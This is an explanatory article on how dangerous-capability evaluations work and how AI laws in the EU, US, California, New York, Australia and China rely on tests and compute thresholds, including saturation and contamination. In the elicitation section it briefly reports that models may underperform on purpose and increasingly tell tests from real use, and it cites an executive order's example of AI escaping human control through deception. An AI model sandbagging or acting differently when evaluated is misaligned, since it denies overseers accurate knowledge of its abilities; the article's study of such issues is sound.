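# Obsolescence of dangerous-capability evaluations in AI regulation

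## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and how can a law depend on one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make serious harm easier, such as helping a person make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out a long harmful project without human direction. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments rely partly on the results for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn the companies' testing practices into legal duties.

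Laws change slowly, but many dangerous-capability evaluations have stopped being informative within months. This happens because leading models score near the maximum (saturation), because a model was trained on the questions (contamination), or because the danger lies in something the test does not measure. How much this matters to a regulator depends on what a result could show originally and how the law uses the result.

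*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves the term "dangerous capability" for a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno compares what an attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder. A state weapons programme starts with most of the rungs, such as scientists, money, materials and buildings, while a novice starts with few. A model matters to the extent that it supplies the rungs an attacker lacks. The danger a model poses therefore depends partly on who is using it, so a test needs an imagined user as well as a task.

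### The main forms of test

The simplest tests are question sets. Each is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading scientific literature, interpreting figures and working with DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote to test practical laboratory know-how.

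In an agent task, the model uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work through many steps towards a goal. Cybench, for example, is a set of computer security tasks. Software can usually grade both question sets and agent tasks, so a developer can repeat them on every new model. According to Zhang, however, both capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse, where a person gets stuck, asks again and tries something else.

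In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and look for the worst the model can do. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which is impossible with a fixed set of questions. But Bengio and colleagues report that results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model has, and some researchers doubt that the method gives reproducible results at all. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports record what the model gave the tester but rarely include a baseline measure of what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

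An uplift trial supplies that baseline. Researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from a comparable group, and compare how well the two do the same task. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. These trials come closest to answering the question a regulator cares about, but they are slow. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, complained that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish.

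### Proxies, and the logic of ruling out

Testers cannot responsibly build a weapon to check whether a model would help someone build one, so every test measures a proxy that is close to the harm but safe to observe. The proxy can mislead in either direction. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that are quick, cheap to run, and easy to specify, grade and optimise for. A model may do well on those tasks but badly in messy real work, or it may do better in real work than a cheap, short test allowed.

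CSIS reports two results from biology that illustrate the gap. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people worked in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage work. Both findings can be correct, since carrying out a protocol takes several steps beyond writing it.

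A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation does not prove that a model could cause harm. A low score can be more useful. Suppose a certain kind of attacker could cause the harm with the model's help only if the model could do some task T, and any model able to do T would pass the test. Then a model that fails cannot do T, and the attacker cannot cause the harm with its help. Evaluators call this inference "ruling out" a dangerous capability. A pass is less conclusive because, even if the model can do T, the attacker may still lack the necessary materials, equipment or laboratory skill.

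The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on its two assumptions. One is that the tester got the model to show the most it can do, a process called elicitation. Better elicitation can change the result greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. Another project then ran the same model with better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. Anyone who had ruled out the capability based on the 5% result would have been wrong about a model that already existed.

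Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the usual means of eliciting a model's capabilities: more computing time per answer, supporting software (scaffolding), tools, extra training on the task, and careful prompt wording. Developers do not always use them. Anthropic's policy change log (2026) records that some of the company's evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. Elicitation is harder for outside evaluators because companies often give them limited access, information and time, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model might also underperform on purpose. Bengio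 and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which would make deliberate underperformance harder to rule out.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker, since a patient one with money can make more attempts than a hurried one. Zhang asks whether a tester should count success within five attempts or within a hundred. If a model succeeds on 3% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, over five attempts, and 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, over a hundred.

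The other assumption is that the test covers the steps that matter. A model that fails at one stage of a task may still help an attacker who can already do that stage or get help with it elsewhere. For instance, a low score on chemistry questions is weak evidence of how much the model could help a trained chemist with something else. Testers can also only cover the routes to harm they have thought of.

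Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can set a lower limit on what a model can do but never an upper one. Taken strictly, this means an evaluation can never rule out a dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, because testers then need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the capability. Testers may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Still, they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet this standard. The exception also no longer applies when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because attackers can then do nearly everything the testers can.

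For some years companies still relied on tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still said that the models' limitations had given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. By February 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biological tests. The company said that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the passes were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". That description seems right, because the tests supported a firm conclusion only when models failed them.

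### From a threshold to a safeguard

A capability threshold gives a test result consequences by setting a level of ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply. Nine of the twelve published company policies contain such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. These companies promise that if a model reaches a threshold, they will protect it better against theft, block certain uses, or hold it back.

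OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives anyone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, where a model could make a new kind of threat possible, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

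Every model that the policy covers first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability level in question. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability without further study. If they are above, it can declare that the model has reached that level or ask for a deeper study by red-teamers or in a laboratory. Company leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI runs the tests at the most capable settings on a version of the model that rarely refuses, but still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capability.

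The policy had a serious test in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded from benchmarks and expert-led assessments that Astra did meet the threshold, and the company restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days later with stronger protections. OpenAI introduced the first safeguards because it could not rule out the capability, some weeks before it established that Astra had it.

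OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity refers to working attacks on "many" well-defended systems and sets no score, so people have to decide whether the evidence meets it. According to Bengio and colleagues, xAI and Magic have instead written thresholds as benchmark scores. That leaves much less room for argument about whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the policy then depends on the quality of the benchmark.

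### What a test can do in a rule

These policies began as voluntary promises, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A test used in a legal rule can serve any of three purposes.

A law can use a dangerous-capability evaluation to decide which models it covers, for example by imposing duties only on models that score above a threshold. Every model that might qualify must then be tested, so the test has to be cheap and give similar results whoever runs it, which rules out uplift trials. Developers would also have a reason not to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, since a low score would exempt it from those duties.

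A test can also supply evidence for a risk assessment, as it does under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers run benchmarks, red-teaming or uplift studies and use the results to judge whether a risk is acceptable. A weak test probably does less damage in this role than in others, because an assessor who knows it is weak can discount it and look at other evidence.

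A law can also make a test a condition for release, so that a developer may not put a model on the market until the result is satisfactory. If a model falls in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, where the tests show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, the same evidence leads to different outcomes depending on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that must rule out the capability has to withhold the model or release it with extra safeguards, but can release it unchanged if the regulator must prove the danger.

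Whatever the test is used for, the legislator must choose how closely to specify it. A named-test rule specifies a particular test, score or numerical measure. An invented example is "No developer may release a model that scores above 70% on the National Virology Test, 2026 edition, unless it screens users' requests for dangerous biology." A rule that applies above a stated amount of computing power used in training is also a named-test rule, because the numerical measure need not be a test score.

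A process rule requires a developer to test and report but leaves the choice of tests open. An equivalent invented rule might read: "Before release, a developer must assess by the best available methods whether its model could help a novice to make a biological weapon, and must send the regulator its methods and results." The developer can replace an outdated test without waiting for an amendment, but the regulator needs people who can tell whether the developer chose good tests.

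## Which tests and scores do current rules name?

None of the main binding rules on advanced AI names a specific public benchmark for biological, cyber or autonomous capability. These rules include the EU's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and China's standard for generative AI services. Neither Australia's proposed law nor the current US executive order would add such a benchmark. xAI and Magic have gone further than legislators by writing benchmark scores into their own policies. Legislators have usually named training compute instead, which is the total amount of calculation used to make a model.

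The table gives the position in December 2026, with one earlier order included because later rules borrowed its number.

| Rule | Test or number | What it is used for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Benchmarks and evaluations, none by name | Helps the European Commission decide whether to add a model to that class | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
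| EU AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art protocols, none by name | Supplies evidence about a model's risks | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmarks and threshold | Decides which models the government would like to see early | In force; voluntary for developers |
| US Treasury rule on outbound investment | 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ training operations | Decides which investments in Chinese AI need notification or are illegal | In force since January 2025 |
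| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Decides which models and developers the law covers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Decides which models and developers the law covers | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Australia, proposed AI Standards legislation | Independent evaluation, no method named | Supplies evidence about a model's risks | Not passed |
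| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Pass marks for acceptable answers and refusals | Checks the content a service produces | In force since November 2025; a recommended standard |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Decided which models carried federal duties | Rescinded in January 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical methods "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Neither criterion specifies a test, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities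 if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the argument too weak. When a model is below 10²⁵ and its provider has not notified the Commission, the Commission must make the case for including it.

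Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for designating general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the compute and the number of users. The only criterion with a figure concerns market impact, not ability. The law presumes a high impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Point (e) refers to "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model" and mentions its autonomy and the tools it can use, but names no benchmark or score. The European Commission has advised that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model could therefore be designated because of its result on an autonomy test, but a company cannot tell from the law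 which test or score would lead to that.

The drafters expected the compute figure to become outdated. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law has already given it. Article 52 lets it update Annex XIII in the same way. The Commission could therefore write a named benchmark into EU law without a new statute.

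By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing even the compute figure, although tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

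The Commission has proposals to work from. In the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended regular reviews of the compute threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts. Another study in the collection proposed a combined benchmark score. The method takes many models' results on a varied set of existing benchmarks and uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to find the combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model's place on that combined scale serves as a measure of its capability.

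A combined score would be harder to distort than a single benchmark, because one contaminated test would have less influence on it. It would still need a supply of new tests, because no weighting can separate the leading models if they have reached the top of every benchmark in the set. A scale of general capability would also be a poor guide to a specific danger, since two models could have the same score while one was much better at virology.

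Once a model is in the class, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires its provider to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. This is a process rule, in the terms introduced above. The results serve as evidence for assessing and reducing risk, and the article does not require a particular score for release.

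A "standardised" protocol may no longer be "state of the art", because many people have to agree on it first and researchers may have moved on by then. There is currently no official standard for general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month. In the meantime, providers can rely on the EU's code of practice or show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Only a harmonised standard, requested by the Commission and published by the EU, would give a company that follows it a legal presumption of compliance.

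The Act's other standards suggest how long this could take. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. If the Commission asked for a standard on model evaluation in December 2026 and the work took as long, the standard would appear in the spring of 2030. If it named particular benchmarks, it would probably already be obsolete.

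These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

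### Why compute became the usual number

In the United States, the compute threshold began as a stopgap. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Order 14110, 2023) defined the models it covered mostly by what they could do. A "dual-use foundation model" was a large general model that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological and similar weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

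Applying that definition would have required dangerous-capability evaluations with agreed thresholds, and the government had none. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and its partners 270 days to launch work on benchmarks, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity. Until then, it relied on training compute, applying duties to models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, point out in their article *Beyond FLOPs* that these figures were meant to be temporary. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California and New York later adopted the general figure of 10²⁶.

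European legislators also turned to compute late. The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. After ChatGPT appeared during negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models and used compute to identify them. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation research centre CERRE, criticises this as a significant shift away from a law that did not depend on any particular technology. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability and 10²⁵ as an "initial threshold", to be supplemented with benchmarks. In a passage quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the Commission adds that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". On that view, a large training run is a reason to examine a model more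 closely, not evidence that it is dangerous.

Compute is attractive to a legislator because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over.

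This is why Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission when it learns that a model *will* meet the condition. A benchmark score would come too late for that. A developer also cannot escape a compute threshold through weak elicitation, because that does not reduce the number of operations already used. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute thresholds but agree that the criteria for coverage must be clear, and they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

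Compute is a weak measure of danger because it counts what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Developers have found several ways to get more ability out of each operation. In a "mixture of experts" design, for example, only part of the model works on each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time needs about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. This is half as many as the 100-billion-parameter model above needs, although the model is ten times as large.

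Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the same saving were possible at the largest scale, a developer could match a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations while staying below 10²⁵. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save even more computing power. None of the thresholds counts the computing power used to run the finished model, although giving a model more time per answer is a standard way to get a higher score.

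The threshold needs updating, but the direction is less obvious. Article 51 mentions two reasons for a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which call for opposite adjustments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given dangerous ability each year, so regulators must lower the threshold to keep catching that ability. Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold, and regulators must raise it to cover only the most advanced ones.

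The Act's wording gives some support for raising the compute threshold. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever the frontier does. France and Germany's request for a higher threshold is consistent with that definition. But a novice doesn't need more help to make a known pathogen just because the best models have improved. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may no longer have "high-impact capabilities" under the Act but still be able to give that help. A single compute threshold cannot track both the frontier and a fixed danger, and a regulator concerned with biological weapons would have reason to resist an increase.

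Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that a threshold might lead developers to choose designs because they use little compute, whatever their other merits, or to stop training just below the threshold and release a worse model than they could have built. Leading companies seem unlikely to stop early, because they compete on capability and their models would soon fall behind. Stopping early is more plausible for a smaller company that is near the threshold and would find the extra duties expensive.

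Regulators can improve the compute measure by setting more than one threshold. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in effect since January 2025, requires investors to notify the government of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10²³ operations. It prohibits certain deals involving systems above 10²⁵, or above 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold is lower, like the one in the 2023 order, because a specialised model can be dangerous in its field even if it is small by general standards. The lower threshold does not cover a general-purpose model that has learned biology from ordinary text, because biological sequences would make up only a small part of its training data.

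### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for extra duties. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, all developers of such models have some obligations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a company-wide "frontier AI framework" and release reports summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk.

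California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It does not prescribe a test for predicting such an incident. Instead, each large developer sets its own capability thresholds and describes in its framework how it will assess them. The law therefore uses a named test to decide which developers it covers, but the duties it imposes on them concern process.

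Anthropic called the compute threshold of 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed the bill, but warned that some powerful models might escape it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 partly because small specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The new law acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may also pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed". It calls for the California Department of Technology to assess the definition by 1 January 2027, but the department, unlike the European Commission, cannot change the number itself.

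New York's RAISE Act also imposes safety and reporting duties on developers of frontier models. The governor signed it in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. The bill the legislature passed used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but also required that the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from models that met both conditions. Covering distilled models closes one of the gaps described above, because a distilled model can inherit much of a larger model's ability while using a small fraction of the compute. A bill proposed in Arizona, HB 4098, has the same three elements.

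Many other state laws apply regardless of a model's capabilities. Colorado's, for example, covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions in areas such as employment, housing or health care. Such a law needs no capability threshold, but it doesn't stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person isn't offering a regulated service.

### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

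The US federal government has since returned to defining models by what they can do, but only in cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The order is the only rule in the table that uses a score on a dangerous-capability evaluation to decide whether a model is covered.

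Meeting the threshold has very few consequences for the developer. The order provides for a voluntary framework under which a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government can also choose those partners together, to give operators of critical infrastructure an early chance to strengthen their defences. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for a new model. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, or take part and release its model whatever the result.

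CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework by the start of August, but that a White House official gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but still unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what score makes a model "covered", or whether the benchmarks can still distinguish between the best models. However, the test is easy to replace, because the order contains no score and officials can change the benchmarks without amending it.

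The 30-day reviews may already cover more than the order does. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, writes that a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology conducts them, and that they cover possible misuse for biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. The order's own benchmarking process is limited to cyber capabilities, so any official threshold for biology would have to come from somewhere else.

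### Australia's proposal and China's pass marks

Australia may become the next country to make evaluation compulsory. Mills reported in November 2026 that the government's proposed AI Standards legislation would require companies with frontier models to allow independent evaluation and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Parliament had not passed it. The proposal specified no evaluation method, so it would be a process rule like Article 55. But Article 55 makes the provider responsible for evaluating the model, whereas the Australian plan would let an outside party examine it.

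GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard for generative AI services, sets pass marks for the content a service produces, but not for its dangerous capabilities. The standard took effect in November 2025 and grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. TC260-003 requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and content contrary to "core socialist values". The provider must put at least 1,000 of these questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

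The Chinese approach fixes the score but lets the provider write the questions. This makes it easy to replace questions that have become too familiar, but a score of 90% isn't comparable between providers because their questions may differ in difficulty. The required scores also can't replace a capability threshold. A model that refuses every question about pathogens does well on the refusal test, however much it knows about them, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find out what the model could do if someone got past the refusals.

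## How does a test stop telling regulators anything?

A test result is useful evidence if a dangerous model and a harmless one would probably get different results. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the result if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is harmless. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

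In a hypothetical test of biological know-how, a model passes by showing that it has this know-how, so a pass is evidence of danger. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models pass, and so do 10% of harmless ones. The harmless models that pass have the know-how but would not in practice enable anyone to cause harm. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 9.5. A fail has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, so it divides the odds by 18.

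If a regulator believed beforehand that one new model in five was dangerous, a pass would raise the probability that a given model was dangerous to about 70%, and a fail would lower it to about 1.4%. A fail is the stronger evidence, so companies could use such tests to rule out danger. About 73% of new models would fail.

The pass rates of harmless and dangerous models can both change while the questions stay the same. Saturation and contamination let more of the harmless models pass. A new capability profile, meaning a change in models' strengths and weaknesses or in the tools and computing time they work with, can cause more of the dangerous models to fail.

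### Saturation

As models' general abilities improve, they score higher on a fixed test of biological know-how, whether or not they can supply the other things an attacker lacks. Suppose that 94% of harmless models eventually pass the invented test. A pass then multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.95 / 0.94, or 1.01, which raises the regulator's estimate from 20% to 20.2%. A fail divides the odds by only 1.2, because 6% of harmless models fail, compared with 5% of dangerous ones.

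A fail could remain strong evidence that a model is harmless if dangerous models almost never failed. If 99.9% of dangerous models passed, for example, a fail would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by 60. But only 6 in 100 harmless models would fail, compared with 90 in 100 when the test was new, and the regulator would learn almost nothing about the harmless models that passed.

A test becomes uninformative at the top of its scale before every model has a perfect score. Suppose that one model solves 39 of 40 tasks and another solves all 40. The usual estimate of the sampling error in a score is

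SE = √(s(1 − s) / n),

where s is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For the first model, s is 0.975 and n is 40, so the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, or one task. The two models differ by one standard error, and statisticians usually want about two before they call a difference real.

If a model has a 97.5% chance of solving each task independently, it will solve exactly 39 in about 37% of runs and all 40 in about 36%, so the same model could easily produce both results. But a model that solves all 40 could also be far better than one that solves 39, and the test wouldn't show this because it has no harder tasks.

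A longer test reduces the sampling error. With 400 tasks, the difference between scores of 390 and 400 would be too large to put down to chance. More tasks of the same difficulty would still not show a regulator whether either model can do something harder, but harder tasks can. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were one percentage point apart on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and nine points apart on a harder version with more answer options.

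Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models are statistically indistinguishable and also near the highest score that seems attainable. If the best models are indistinguishable but far below that ceiling, the benchmark has merely "stagnated", and a better generation of models may separate again. The researchers calculate an index,

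S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, measured in standard errors. S is 1 when the models tie and falls towards 0 as they separate. A value of 0.7 or more, which the researchers count as high saturation, corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 reached that level. The proportion was 43% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 55% among those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant. The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimated sampling error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, which makes scores look noisier than the usual formula does. With the usual formula, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the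 same saturation category.

These were also general benchmarks, and the researchers wanted to know whether the best five models could be told apart. A regulator instead has to decide whether a model is above or below some dangerous level of ability. A test on which all the leading models score 98% may still be useful for checking a small, cheap model that scores 40%. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can mean that models have truly mastered a task. If the tested ability were itself the danger, saturation would correctly indicate that the leading models were dangerous. But when the test measures only a proxy for the danger, regulators cannot tell from the scores whether nearly all new models are dangerous or the proxy has become too easy.

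Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the process one question at a time. In their model, the power of a question to distinguish between leading models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the leading models, and z is the question's exposure, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The function φ is largest when its argument is zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the models' ability. If it is much easier, every leading model gets it right, and if it is much harder, they all get it wrong. As c rises, the useful part of the test shrinks to its hardest questions and then disappears. The formula is an assumption, not a measurement, but it does explain why a test can have hundreds of questions and only a handful that matter.

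### Contamination

The z in that formula stands for a different problem, the leak of answers into training data, which can ruin a question that is still hard. Researchers publish a test with its answers so that others can check the work, and copies appear in papers, code repositories and forum posts. A developer who collects text from the web to train a model collects those copies too. The model can then reproduce some of the answers, which raises its score without any gain in ability.

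Suppose a model would score 60% on a test by working out the answers, but it has also memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions. Its expected score is 25% + (75% × 60%), or 70%. If the threshold were 65%, the model would exceed it only because of contamination.

During a test, a model with a browser can also find a page that reproduces the answers. Searching the web is fair, since a real attacker can do it too. But an attacker's problem has no answer key online, so if the model found one, its score overstates what it has shown it can do.

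If contamination in the invented example raises the share of harmless models that pass from 10% to 30%, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 3.2 instead of 9.5, while a fail still divides them by 14. Moderate contamination therefore mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. A model that has seen the answers and still fails probably lacks the ability, if it was trying. The practical risk is that a developer will dismiss a real pass as memorisation and nobody outside the company will be able to show otherwise.

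Accusations of contamination are hard to settle from scores. In 2025, critics said Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark data, which Meta disputed, according to Stanford HAI. Developers have a clear motive to inflate scores they can advertise, but much less reason to train on a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a high score brings extra duties. Contamination of these evaluations is therefore more likely to be accidental.

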